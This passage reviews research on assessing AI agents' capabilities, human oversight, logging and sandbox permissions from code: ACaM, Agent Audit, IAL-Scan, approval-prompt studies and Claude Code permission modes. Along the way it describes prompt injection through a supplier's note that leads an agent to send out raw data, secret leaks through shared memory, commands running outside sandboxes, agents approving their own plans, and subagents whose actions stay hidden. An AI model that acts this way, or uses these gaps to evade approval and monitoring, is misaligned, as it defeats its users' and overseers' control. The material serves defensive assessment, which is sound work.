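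To recognise a conduit, ACaM needs rules about how software libraries behave, such as a rule that `redis.set()` writes to a shared store. Fixed rules cover the common cases, and a language model reviews them once for each codebase and adds any that are missing. ACaM then applies the rules mechanically, so if the model invents a function, the rule for it matches nothing in the code.

Each conduit gets a starting label of PUBLIC, INTERNAL or SECRET. PUBLIC marks untrusted data, which an attacker could have supplied. The environment variable is SECRET because its name indicates a credential, the network calls are PUBLIC, and `STATE` is INTERNAL by default. A language model also proposes labels. ACaM keeps whichever of the two labels is closer to SECRET, so the model can raise a starting label but never lower it.

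ACaM then lists the properties to check for each component. Nineteen core properties are the same for every agent, so an assessor can compare agents directly. They include whether the component reads secrets, writes files, contacts the network, starts other programs or executes code that the model has written. A language model also proposes extra properties for the particular agent. For the news agent, it proposes checking whether a secret passes between the tools through shared memory.

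The static analysis follows data through the code. It treats each key in a dictionary separately, so `STATE["token"]` becomes SECRET while `STATE["lang"]` stays INTERNAL. It also tracks secrets and untrusted data separately, because a secret can leak, while an untrusted web page can carry instructions that the model might follow. With a single scale, a mixture of the two would be labelled SECRET, and the analysis would no longer show that part of it came from outside.

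Next, ACaM fills in the properties using static analysis and a language model. Static analysis fills in those that follow directly from the code. For example, `get_news` reads a SECRET variable, so "reads a secret" is YES, and the language model cannot change that answer. Other properties depend on what the code is for. A program might branch on `user.role` or `user.lang`, and static analysis finds the same kind of branch in both cases, but only the first is likely to control privileges. The language model fills in these properties one component at a time.

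In the example, the model classifies `get_news` as not leaking the token, because the tool sends it to the news service to log in. The model also classifies the token as unnecessary for the preferences server, so whether `sync_prefs` leaks a secret depends on whether `get_news` has put one in `STATE`. ACaM records that dependency as a condition, then rechecks the whole graph until it can resolve no more conditions.

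| Property | Answer for each tool alone | Answer for the whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| `get_news` reads a secret | YES | YES |
| `get_news` leaks a secret itself | NO | NO |
| `get_news` passes on a secret that later escapes | Only if `sync_prefs` leaks | YES |
| `sync_prefs` reads a secret | Only if `get_news` stores one in `STATE` | YES |
| `sync_prefs` leaks a secret | Only if `get_news` stores one in `STATE` | YES |

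The flow graph with its final labels and properties attached is called the Agent Capability Property Graph. ACaM searches it for nine kinds of risky path. One kind runs from a SECRET conduit to an external destination, such as the route from the environment variable through `get_news`, `STATE` and `sync_prefs` to the preferences server. The search uses no language model, but a separate language model then reviews each path and rejects apparent false alarms.

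The graph describes a worst case. Once untrusted or secret data from any tool reaches the model, ACaM assumes the model could pass it to every other tool. ACaM also ignores code that cleans data, because whether cleaning is enough depends on where the data goes next.

### What ACaM's scores measure

Santra and colleagues collected 43 agents, with about six tools each on average, from public GitHub repositories. They annotated 24 agents by hand. Ten are unmodified agents from the collection, and 14 are copies of those ten in which the researchers planted one or two hidden leaks.

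For the 19 core properties, the score is macro-F1. F1 combines precision (how many of the system's answers are right) with recall (how many of the true answers it finds). Macro-F1 calculates F1 separately for each possible answer, such as YES or NO, and averages them, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. For the planted leaks, the researchers broke each chain into seven facts, including the secret, the route and the exit. A system gets one point for each fact it matches fully and half a point for each partial match, and its score is the total divided by seven.

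| Test | ACaM | Static analysis only | Language model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties, 10 unmodified agents | 0.973 | 0.944 | 0.810 |
| Properties, 14 altered copies | 0.993 | 0.923 | 0.818 |
| Properties, average of the two groups | 0.983 | 0.934 | 0.814 |
| Planted chains, 14 altered copies | 0.980 | 0.342 | 0.903 |

In the first three rows, "static analysis only" means ACaM without its language model. In the last row, it means Pysa, a conventional taint tracker that does not represent a model choosing tools.

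The property scores suggest that an automated system can answer a fixed set of questions about an agent's code nearly as a careful human reader would. But the scores cover few distinct agents, since the 14 copies share most of their code with the other ten. The researchers who defined the properties also annotated them. They did not annotate the extra properties that ACaM proposes for each agent, so the 98.3% figure does not measure the accuracy of those extra properties.

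Static analysis alone scored at least 0.949 on 12 of the 14 altered copies, but only 0.692 and 0.428 on the other two. Adding the language model raised the average score by seven points, and almost nine-tenths of that gain came from those two copies. The language model therefore adds little to the results on core properties for most of these agents, but leaving it out would occasionally produce a badly wrong profile.

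ACaM's score of 0.980 shows that it is good at reconstructing the kinds of leak its designers planted, including leaks through shared memory and separate programs, both of which it tracks explicitly. The language models that scored 0.903 could usually name the secret and the exit, but they missed the full route in 40% of cases, compared with 7% for ACaM. In another respect the comparison favored the language models, because the researchers used the best of three prompting methods for each agent. The score does not count false alarms or measure how often ACaM would find naturally occurring leaks.

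The test on all 43 unmodified agents comes closer to that. ACaM reported 123 paths involving code execution or exposed credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each exists in the code. It also reported about 1,800 less severe paths, which only a language model checked. Most of these are routes by which outside text could reach the agent's model, and many useful agents need such routes. Without a full list of paths, the researchers couldn't measure how many ACaM missed.

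An attacker may not be able to use a path that exists in the code. The researchers built working attacks for ten of the findings, across nine agents, and six of the attacks ran arbitrary code. In two of those six, the agent ran the attacker's code while loading a file the attacker had altered, before the language model had made any decision.

### Agent Audit and AgentSecGraph

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that uses similar techniques to find security problems, and developers can run it before each release. It applies 57 rules to Python code and the settings files around it. Some rules check for tool inputs that reach dangerous operations, and others check for exposed passwords or for MCP servers with overly broad file access or no sandbox. The scanner gives more weight to a dangerous operation inside a tool than to the same operation elsewhere, since a language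 model may supply the tool's input.

Agent Audit follows tainted data only within a single function. It could catch `tidy_folder`, where the input and the command are in the same function, but could not connect the token in `get_news` with the upload in `sync_prefs`. However, it reads MCP settings that ACaM's source code analysis does not cover.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) introduced AgentSecGraph in October. AgentSecGraph starts from individual operations that could matter for security, such as running a command or deleting a file, and collects evidence about where each operation's input comes from and whether anything restricts it. Cui gives an example of three tools that all run a command. One runs whatever the agent supplies, another replaces the agent's input with a fixed command, and the third checks the input against a list of allowed commands. A search for the operation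 alone would treat all three the same.

| System | What it looks for | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACaM | What each component can do, and paths across the whole agent | 24 annotated agents; 43 unmodified agents | 0.983 on properties; 0.980 on planted chains; 123 severe paths |
| Agent Audit | Known kinds of vulnerability in code and settings | 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities | Found 40, with 6 false alarms |
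| AgentSecGraph | The context of each sensitive operation | 67 repositories | 23,866 operations; evidence of input sources for 41% and of restrictions for 13% |

The three results can't be ranked, because they measure different things. Agent Audit's result is a detection rate. It found 40 of the 42 problems in its benchmark, while Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found 10. But Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves and included MCP problems that Semgrep has no rules for. The result is therefore better evidence that rules written for agents are useful than that Agent Audit would perform as well on new code.

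AgentSecGraph's percentages measure how much evidence it recovered, but nobody checked how much it should have recovered. It found an input source for 84% of the operations that write files but only 2% of those that control a browser. That gap probably reflects what the analysis can follow more than how developers use browsers. Cui also reports that the system preserves 91.1% of the relevant context. This figure comes from nine cases and measures how much known information the graph retains, so it is not a detection rate either.

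Cui reproduced 22 behaviours in a controlled setting. Only one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one more was awaiting disclosure. In the other 20, existing protections or limits on use kept the behaviour from qualifying as a vulnerability. The 22 are not a random sample, but they show why a count of powerful operations is a poor measure of danger.

AgentFlow provides some evidence about errors in analyzing ordinary code. It looks for agents in which text from a prompt could influence a sensitive tool. Wang and colleagues ran it on 5,399 programs, checked 100 of its reports by hand, and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the prompt could influence the tool, but the tool was fairly harmless, such as one that could only read a database. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. The main causes of the misses included custom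 code wrapped around commands, and tools that the program attached while running, so better analysis reduces the problem of custom tools but doesn't remove it.

### Code that the analysis cannot resolve

Some of an agent's behaviour is not in the code that an assessor receives. A remote tool may run on another company's server, in which case the assessor can see the request but not what the server does with it. The code can also change after the inspection. Barke and Murali note that an agent may revise its own memory, plans, instructions or code. A coding assistant is an extreme case because it routinely writes and runs scripts. Static analysis can show that the assistant can run code, but most of the scripts it will run don't exist yet. What those scripts could affect depends on the sandbox and the agent's permissions.

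Other programs load or select some of their code at run time. For example, an agent might load its tools from a list it downloads at startup, or choose a function by a name the user types. The source code then shows that the agent will call a function, but not which one.

When ACaM can't resolve something, it is designed to report UNKNOWN instead of NO. Suppose `get_news` stored its data through a function chosen at run time, and ACaM couldn't determine whether the token ended up in `STATE`. The condition for `sync_prefs` would stay unresolved, and "leaks a secret" would become UNKNOWN. If ACaM treated missing evidence as NO, the agent would appear safe, and developers could improve their results by making their code harder to analyse. The AutoGen rubric makes the opposite error when it rates a missing reply limit as "higher". Reporting UNKNOWN avoids both errors and shows the assessor which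 part to test or ask the developer about.

Santra and colleagues weaken this protection with one exception. If a program constructs a file's location at run time, ACaM can't determine which file the program will read, so it labels the contents INTERNAL by default. Labelling all such contents SECRET would produce too many false alarms, but with the INTERNAL label ACaM can miss a leak if the file contains a password. An assessor who cares about credentials would have to check these file reads separately.

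UNKNOWN also doesn't help when the code is clear but its purpose isn't. A tool that uploads a folder could be making a backup or stealing data. *SkillsMetric* (2026) reports that static analysis of malicious add-ons for agents works well when an attack leaves unusual patterns in the code but fails when ordinary code serves a harmful purpose. ACaM uses its language model for judgements of this kind. If the model gets one wrong, the graph will contain a YES or NO with no sign of doubt.

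### Reach without oversight

Even a complete list of what an agent's tools can reach would leave much of its autonomy unmeasured. ACaM measures what Cihon and colleagues call impact, but not what they call oversight. None of its 19 core properties records whether a person must approve an action or how long the agent can continue without approval. But AgentFlow's graph includes approval rules, so it can show which routes to a tool pass through an approval gate.

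The two kinds of information are most useful together. A person asked to approve `sync_prefs` would probably see a request to synchronise preferences and allow it. The approval gate would work as the developer intended, but the token would still be sent, because the person would have no reason to suspect that the upload contained it.

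## Reading step limits, human approval and logging from code

An assessor judging human oversight has to read the code that limits how long an agent runs, makes it ask a person, and records what it does. The AutoGen rubric covers these controls under orchestration, human-in-the-loop and observability, and the assessor scores most of them by looking up a parameter. The parameter shows that a control exists, but how much oversight the control gives people depends on which actions it covers and what they see when it operates, which is harder to read from code.

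### How an agent's loop ends

In OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent toolkits, the model's output normally determines when the agent has finished. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the loop ends when the model produces text of the required type and requests no tools. If the model hands the task to another agent, the loop continues with that agent.

A step limit stops an agent if its model keeps requesting tools. Both toolkits call this setting `max_turns`, where a turn is one pass through the loop. According to Anthropic, an agent with no limits runs until the model finishes on its own.

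The turn limit is easy to find, but it restricts the agent less than it seems to, because one turn can include several tool calls and one call can start a script that runs for hours. In Anthropic's toolkit, the count also restarts for each message still queued when the agent reaches the limit. A separate spending cap applies to total spending across those messages, including spending by subagents, which handle parts of the main agent's task. When both are set, the spending cap is therefore the better overall limit, although the agent can overshoot it slightly.

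Reaching the step limit doesn't necessarily bring in a person. OpenAI's software raises an error by default, but a developer can have it return a prepared answer instead, and another program could restart the agent.

A missing setting doesn't always mean an unlimited loop, as AG2's default limit showed. *A Typed Lambda Calculus for LLM Agent Composition* (2026) analysed 663 agent configurations from GitHub and identified six other ways a loop can end. Some are outside the configuration file, such as the CrewAI framework's own Python code, which detects completion. AutoGen can end a loop when an agent's message contains a particular phrase, but this works only if the model writes that phrase.

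### Loops that a limit does not cover

A limit can also apply to the wrong loop. Suppose an agent writes a report and a second model checks it:

```python
accepted = False
while not accepted:
    report = run_agent(task, max_turns=10)
    accepted = checker_model(report)
```

Each run of the agent stops within ten turns, but nothing limits how many runs the `while` loop can start. If the checking model rejects every report, the loop never ends. An assessor who searched for `max_turns` would find the ten-turn limit and might wrongly conclude that the agent's work is bounded.

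Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call this kind of failure an infinite agentic loop. Their static analyser, IAL-Scan, looks for it in Python projects built with eight agent frameworks. It first translates each project into a common set of records, including loops, model calls, tool calls, limits and exits. This step is necessary because many loops don't look like loops in the source code. In the LangGraph framework, a developer declares steps and the connections between them, and steps connected in a circle repeat as they would in a `while` loop.

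IAL-Scan then joins the records into a graph and finds groups of nodes that can all reach one another, because a program could loop through such a group repeatedly. It keeps the groups that an agent can enter and that repeat a consequential step, such as a model call or an addition to stored data. For each group, it identifies what decides whether the loop continues and checks whether a limit applies to that decision or to the whole path. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never produce the output that triggers it. In the report example, the checking model decides whether to continue, and the limit of ten applies only inside the loop, so IAL-Scan should flag the loop. Finally, a language model reviews the candidates and can remove false alarms but not add findings.

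Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 repositories. The static stage found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74. The researchers then read the code and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. One of the confirmed cases is in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a message asking for real output and tries again, with no limit on attempts.

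The other six reports were false alarms, so 91.9% of the reports were correct. All six loops had a working limit, such as a framework's default or a counter outside the loop body, that the analysis failed to connect to them.

The study provides less evidence about how many loops IAL-Scan missed. Hou and colleagues compared IAL-Scan with a coding agent and a simpler language model method, and found seven genuine failures among 239 places that only those other methods had flagged. But they ran the comparison only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate. They did not look for misses in the other 6,285, so 47 out of 6,549 is not an estimate of how common the problem is.

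The language model also makes the results less repeatable. In three runs on those 264 projects, the static stage always produced the same 340 candidates, but the final reports covered 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. A failure was confirmed if the researchers found no effective limit in the code, though the agent's own model might still stop every time in practice. Static inspection can establish whether the code guarantees a stop, but not how long the agent will usually run.

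### What one approval covers

Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions require approval.

Suppose one flight-booking agent asks before every click, so a booking might take 60 approvals, most of them for scrolling and opening menus. Another searches airline websites for an hour and asks once, before it pays. The first looks far less autonomous, but both need permission for the payment, which is probably the hardest step to undo. If the second agent also creates accounts and enters passport details during its search, though, it discloses personal data before its user sees any prompt.

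The number of approval prompts matters less than what the agent can do without approval. An assessor can often determine this from the code by listing the tools that change something outside the program and checking whether every route to each tool passes through an approval gate. This method works well when each tool does one thing, but it works badly for an agent that controls a browser, because the same `click` tool can open a menu or buy a ticket, and the code doesn't show which.

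Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval during a run in 15 of 21 production systems, where one approval could cover anything from a single command to a whole session. Recording only that a system "has human approval" would hide these differences. Many systems also let the user choose "always allow", which removes the approval step for that kind of action from then on. The code shows that this option exists, but an assessor would need a particular user's saved settings to know which actions still require approval.

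### What the person sees

As with `sync_prefs`, an agent can ask at the right moment and still get an approval it shouldn't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

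The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
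| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

All four prompts count as the same approval gate under a setting like `human_input_mode`, yet people approved more than twice as many unsafe requests with the shortest prompt as with the most helpful one. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. It is less certain that reorganising the log helped, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The percentages also may not apply to everyday use, where probably far fewer than half of an agent's requests are unsafe.

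An assessor can usually tell from the code what an approval prompt displays, and should record it. Even the exact command does not always show what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

People also approve actions that they could have ruled out in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants wrote rules about what an agent could always do, could never do, or had to ask about. Of their 140 rules, 114 left the decision to a later prompt, so someone inspecting the rules would have seen a lot of human involvement. But the group's agents still carried out 148 actions that overreached, and participants had approved 133 of them at a prompt.

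### Agents that the user never meets

In a system with several agents, the one that talks to the user may not be the one that acts. Cihon and colleagues describe an agent that consults a person while it runs numerous sub-agents that don't. Suppose a research assistant asks its user to approve each answer, while five other agents search, download files and run code. Those actions have already happened by the time the approval prompt appears, so the user can control only the answer.

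The AutoGen rubric rates any mixture of approval settings "middle", whether the unsupervised agents edit poems or run commands on a company's server. A more informative record would list each agent's approval setting, its tools and the other agents it can start.

These settings can also pass from one agent to another. In Anthropic's toolkit, subagents inherit the main agent's mode if that mode skips permission checks, accepts file edits automatically or leaves approval to a classifier. One line in the main program can therefore remove approval checks for subagents defined elsewhere. A subagent returns only its final response to the main agent, so a user who relies on the main agent's account may never learn what steps the subagent took.

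### Approval by silence

Some agents ask for human input but continue if none arrives. Cihon and colleagues note that even an AutoGen agent set to `ALWAYS` may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. Commercial coding agents have similar features. Cognition's Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback by default before proceeding with its plan, and Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that its agent Jules eventually approves its own plan if the user navigates away.

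Strictly speaking, a prompt of this kind is not an approval gate, because the agent doesn't have to wait for anyone. It gives users control only if they are watching. If the timer is in the code, an assessor can partly judge this control by reading how long the timer lasts and whether the agent continues or stops when it runs out.

### Logs for developers and information for users

AutoGen can log every call to an agent, with its input, output, time and cost. These logs help developers find out why a run failed. The user of a flight-booking agent needs different information, such as what the agent is about to buy and how long they have to cancel. Cihon and colleagues warn that users may have no meaningful view of an agent's actions unless someone turns the logs into explanations or dashboards. Closed-source products might offer logs to developers but not to users.

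An assessor can learn from the code what a program records, when it does so and where the record goes, but not whether anyone reads it. A message on the user's screen before a payment might help the user stop it, but a file on the developer's server wouldn't.

Records of actions are much easier to find than chances to intervene. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) covers 63 public sources, 46 of them research papers. Records of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37, but the points at which a person or policy could stop it were clearly visible in only 6. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose sources that described in detail how agents run, so vague documents are unlikely to explain the whole gap, although developers may have controls they don't publish. They argue that logging can become a substitute for accountability. A coding agent may keep a perfect record of a harmful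 change, but the user who reads it afterwards still has to find and repair the mistake.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which participants found basic records of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. A display designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 57.9% of survey respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs. One interviewee found individual permission messages easy to understand but was no longer sure what the agent was doing once permissions were bypassed. Logs may therefore matter most in systems with the fewest approval gates.

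### What an auditor would need

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask whether an outsider could work out afterwards what an agent did. In their example, a company's agent reads customer records and emails someone, who reports the next day that the email disclosed private information. An auditor would need to know what happened, whether it broke a policy and who was responsible.

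They define five dimensions of auditability and propose an Auditability Card, a short form where a system's developers would report on each dimension. The last column of the table summarizes their partial example for Aegis, a tool that checks an agent's tool calls before they run.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example answer for Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Records each tool call with its inputs, output, time and policy decision |
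| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Records allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not chains of delegation |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone tell whether the agent complied? | Stores the decision under configurable rules beside each call |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Identifies the immediate executor and session, but only part of the chain before it |
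| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Signs the records and links them so that alterations show |

The card has a sixth question, about what happens when logs are missing. Aegis has no built-in way to recover them.

A long log can fail on any of these dimensions. If it records that an agent queried a database but omits the query, an auditor can't reconstruct what happened. If a policy requires approval before an agent sends an email but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent complied. Both logs would score "middle" on observability under the AutoGen rubric.

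Nian and colleagues argue that inspection before deployment can provide only partial evidence on all five dimensions. A scan might find that the email tool writes no structured log, or that the code has no place to attach an approval, but it can't certify what a future run will do or what the record of it will contain. Software that monitors the agent has to create that evidence as the agent acts, and an investigator can't later restore a field that left no trace. Aegis shows that this kind of monitoring is practical, adding a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call.

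### What a count of 617 findings can show

Nian and colleagues report a scan of six public agent projects to show how far such projects are from this standard. The scan used Agent Audit, a security scanner by Zhang and colleagues, which produced 617 findings and classified 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tool misuse, where a tool accepts input from the model without checking it.

The scan didn't measure the five dimensions directly. Nian and colleagues reason that a project with basic security gaps is unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit, and they call the result a lower bound. This is plausible for some findings, since an attacker who can run commands through a tool might also alter the logs. But an agent with an unsafe tool can still keep an excellent log of everything the tool did, and an agent can pass every security check without recording anything.

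The findings must also be real for their count to be a lower bound, and a scanner's raw count includes false alarms. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, a later version of Agent Audit produced 680 raw findings, and automated sorting classified 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of these involved privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions. The rate may be different for the other six projects, but the OpenClaw scan shows that a raw count can far exceed the number of actual problems.

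The total also can't be used to compare projects, because a scanner will tend to flag more in a larger codebase. The six projects include a benchmark and a simulation of human behaviour, so they don't represent the agents that companies deploy. The count is good evidence that tools with unchecked inputs are common in these projects, and the flagged code gives a reviewer places to look, but the count doesn't show how many of the six could pass an audit. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem whether static analysis could predict that directly from what each project's logging code would record.

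## What code and settings show about permissions and sandboxes

An assessor can learn an agent's tools, step limit and approval rules from its code and still not know whether the agent could delete a company's customer records. That also depends on the account the agent runs under, the credentials it holds and the machine it runs on. Few repositories contain all of this information, and some of it doesn't exist until a user launches the agent.

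### Six layers of permission

To delete a customer record, the agent needs a tool that can send the request, and any approval gate has to let the call through. The network has to let the request reach the database, and the agent's credential has to allow deletion. If the database is a file on the same machine, the operating system and any container have to allow the change too. People configure these layers in different places.

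| Layer | What it decides | Where to find it | Can someone with only the repository see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which actions the model can request | Orchestration code, MCP settings, remote MCP servers | Mostly, except tools that users add or remote servers supply |
| Approval settings | Which actions wait for a person | Code, project settings, users' and administrators' settings, launch options | Only the code and project settings |
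| Operating-system rights | Which files and programs the agent's account can use | User accounts and file permissions on the machine | Rarely |
| Scope of credentials | What the agent can do in other systems | The service that issued the credential | Often the credential's name, seldom its scope |
| Network rules | Which servers the agent can reach | Sandbox settings, firewalls, proxies, cloud accounts | Only rules that developers keep with the code |
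| Container or virtual machine | What the agent can affect outside its own environment | Container files, deployment settings, the hosting service | The design, if developers include it, but not whether anyone uses it |

An action has to pass every permission or sandbox layer in its path, so one strict layer can rule it out. If the agent's only database credential is read-only, the agent can't use it to delete records, however powerful its tools are. But a delete tool in the code doesn't prove that the agent can delete anything, because another layer may block it.

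Credentials are probably the hardest layer to judge from code. Suppose a program reads a database token from an environment variable. The test server might supply a read-only token and the live server one with full rights. The code is the same on both servers, so an assessor would have to ask whoever runs the database what each token allows.

Code doesn't always show whether an agent runs in a container. A team can keep a container file with its code, but Anthropic describes this as a convention, not an enforcement boundary, because its coding assistant can also run without the container. The AutoGen rubric uses the `use_docker` flag, which doesn't show whether the whole application runs in a container.

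As Anthropic warns, an isolated agent can still leak any data it can read if it has network access, and can damage the project if it can write to the project folder. When an agent runs in a container, an assessor therefore also needs to know which folders the container shares with the host, which credentials are inside it and which servers it can reach.

### One repository under different permissions

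In Claude Code, these layers can vary a lot without any change to the code. People can write permission rules in four kinds of settings file. Project settings are in the repository, and everyone who works on the project shares them. Local settings are in the same folder but normally stay on one person's machine. User settings are in that person's home directory and apply to all their projects. An administrator can add managed settings, which take priority over the others. Launch options can change the settings for a single session. Someone who downloads the repository normally gets only the project settings.

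Here is a small example of such a file:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)"]
  }
}
```

Bash is the tool that runs shell commands. The first rule lets Claude run the project's tests without approval, and the second makes it ask before it uploads code with `git push`. The third blocks its file tools from accessing `.env`, which often holds passwords.

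For most other actions, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In manual mode, the user must approve most file edits, shell commands and network access. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews actions instead. The `bypassPermissions` mode skips nearly all prompts and safety checks. A user can choose it with the launch option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

The next table follows three actions in the example repository, using the rules that Anthropic documents for current versions.

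| How the session starts | Edit a source file | Run `npm run build` | Run `git push` |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a terminal, with no mode set | Runs | Classifier decides | Asks the user |
| The user's own settings choose Manual | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Manual, with the sandbox on | Asks the user | Runs in the sandbox | Asks the user |
| With `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | Runs | Runs | Asks the user |
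| From a script, with no mode set | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The same files therefore allow anything from a session that stops at every step to one that stops only before a push. An assessor rating the repository on human involvement would have to say which kind of session the rating applies to.

The last row shows that a mode's name can mislead. The scripted session is also in Manual mode, but nobody is there to approve actions, so Claude Code refuses any that need approval. This session has less freedom than the ones above it, even though no person supervises it.

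In the third row, the sandbox reduces human involvement. Once a user switches it on, Claude Code by default runs most sandboxed commands without asking for approval, because the operating system already limits what they can reach. Anthropic notes that this applies even in Manual mode, so a shell command can change a source file without approval, even though the same change made with the edit tool would need it. An assessor who treated the sandbox and the approval gate as independent safeguards would miss that turning on the sandbox removes some of the approval prompts.

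The first row depends on the software version, because Anthropic changed the starting mode from Manual to auto in stages. For some versions, it also depended on the customer's subscription. The project's files record neither the version nor the subscription.

### Which project settings take effect

Claude Code limits what a project's settings can permit, which protects people who download a stranger's repository. The project's `ask` and `deny` rules apply immediately in every mode, but its `allow` rules take effect only after the user accepts a dialog that lists what the project would permit. Scripted runs never show that dialog, so they ignore `allow` rules unless someone has already trusted the folder. A project also can't start its users in auto mode or `bypassPermissions`.

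Project settings also let an assessor read some of the restrictions that will apply, even without knowing how much freedom each user will add. These restrictions apply only if the session loads the project settings, which a user can exclude with a launch option. Lists of forbidden commands are less reliable evidence, because Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, found that at least 69% of 1,709 such lists from GitHub failed to fully block what they were meant to block.

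The permission mode is especially hard to predict from the files when project settings request auto mode. Claude Code ignores the request, but it also skips the user's own default and uses the built-in one, which is normally auto mode in a current terminal session. By these rules, someone who had chosen Manual for all their projects could still end up in auto mode if a project requests it.

### What the sandbox setting leaves open

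The third rule in the example shows why permissions and sandboxes are separate layers. It stops Claude's file tools, and the file commands Claude Code recognises, from reading `.env`, but it does not stop a program that opens the file itself. Blocking every shell process from reading the file requires the sandbox.

That sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, it covers shell commands and the processes they start, but Claude's file tools and any local MCP servers run outside it. The file tools still follow permission rules, but Anthropic says that local MCP servers run with the user's full access. An agent with a sandboxed shell could therefore use an MCP server to change files that the shell can't.

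The setting also doesn't guarantee that a sandbox is running, because Claude Code runs commands without one if required software is missing or the platform doesn't support it. If two developers had identical settings, but one used a Mac and the other used Windows without a Linux subsystem, only the Mac user would have a sandbox. A separate setting, `failIfUnavailable`, makes Claude Code exit when the sandbox is unavailable.

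Even when the sandbox is working, some commands can run outside it. Users can exclude commands that don't work in the sandbox, and Claude may retry a failed command outside it. Depending on the mode and rules, that retry might need the user's approval, go to the classifier, or run without either check. Users can turn retries off.

An assessor who finds `sandbox.enabled` set to `true` still needs to check at least the platform, the response to a failed start, the excluded commands and the retry setting. Some of this is quicker to check with a small run-time test. In the test described in Anthropic's documentation, the user asks Claude to create a file in a location that the sandbox should protect. If the file appears, the sandbox probably isn't working.

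Isolation matters much more when users launch Claude Code with the option that skips approval. Anthropic tells them to run the whole program inside a container, virtual machine or similar boundary, because the shell sandbox alone is not enough. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code normally won't start with this option under the unrestricted root account, but it doesn't check whether it is running in a container.

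Finding the launch option in a start-up script is good evidence that the agent will run with almost no approvals. How much damage the agent could do depends on whether the script runs on a temporary virtual machine with no credentials or on a laptop with the developer's personal files and the keys to the company's servers.

### Auditing the code that enforces permissions

Settings restrict an agent only if the software applies them correctly. A permission check might come too late, for example, or cover the wrong folder. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) looks for such mistakes in OpenClaw, which runs on the user's computer with the user's access rights. It audits the runtime, the paper's term for the orchestration code that builds prompts, carries out tool calls and enforces permissions.

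The University at Buffalo researchers started with 602 security advisories (public notices of flaws) that OpenClaw's developers had published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They recovered the faulty source code for 446 of them. Using the 229 of these from before April, they wrote search rules for two code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. Many of the rules look for a risky operation that lacks the necessary check, such as opening a file without confirming that it is inside the permitted folder. After finishing the rules, the researchers tested them once on the other 217 advisories.

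| Scanner | Test advisories found with standard rules | With the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The improvement is large, and the new rules did about as well on the test advisories as on those the researchers had used to write the rules. With rules written for agents, static inspection can find many flaws in the code that enforces permissions.

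The percentages are based on a lenient test. The researchers counted an advisory as found if a scanner flagged anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw. A match could therefore be harmless code in the right file, and some matches probably were, because the rules raise many false alarms. On the full OpenClaw code in June, the two scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 findings. One reviewer checked 25 from each and judged three in each group correct, or 12%. A finding counted as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule describes, even if an attacker could not exploit it.

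One of the six correct findings came from a rule that looks for a sandbox mode that is off by default. Code shows this kind of fact well because the default value is in the file.

To spot other flaws, the auditor has to know the intended policy, which isn't in the file. For example, code that opens a workspace without checking who owns it can look normal, even though it lets one user open another's. Ten advisories involved this kind of mistake, in which a user could choose the identifier of someone else's resource, and the two extended scanners found five and six of them.

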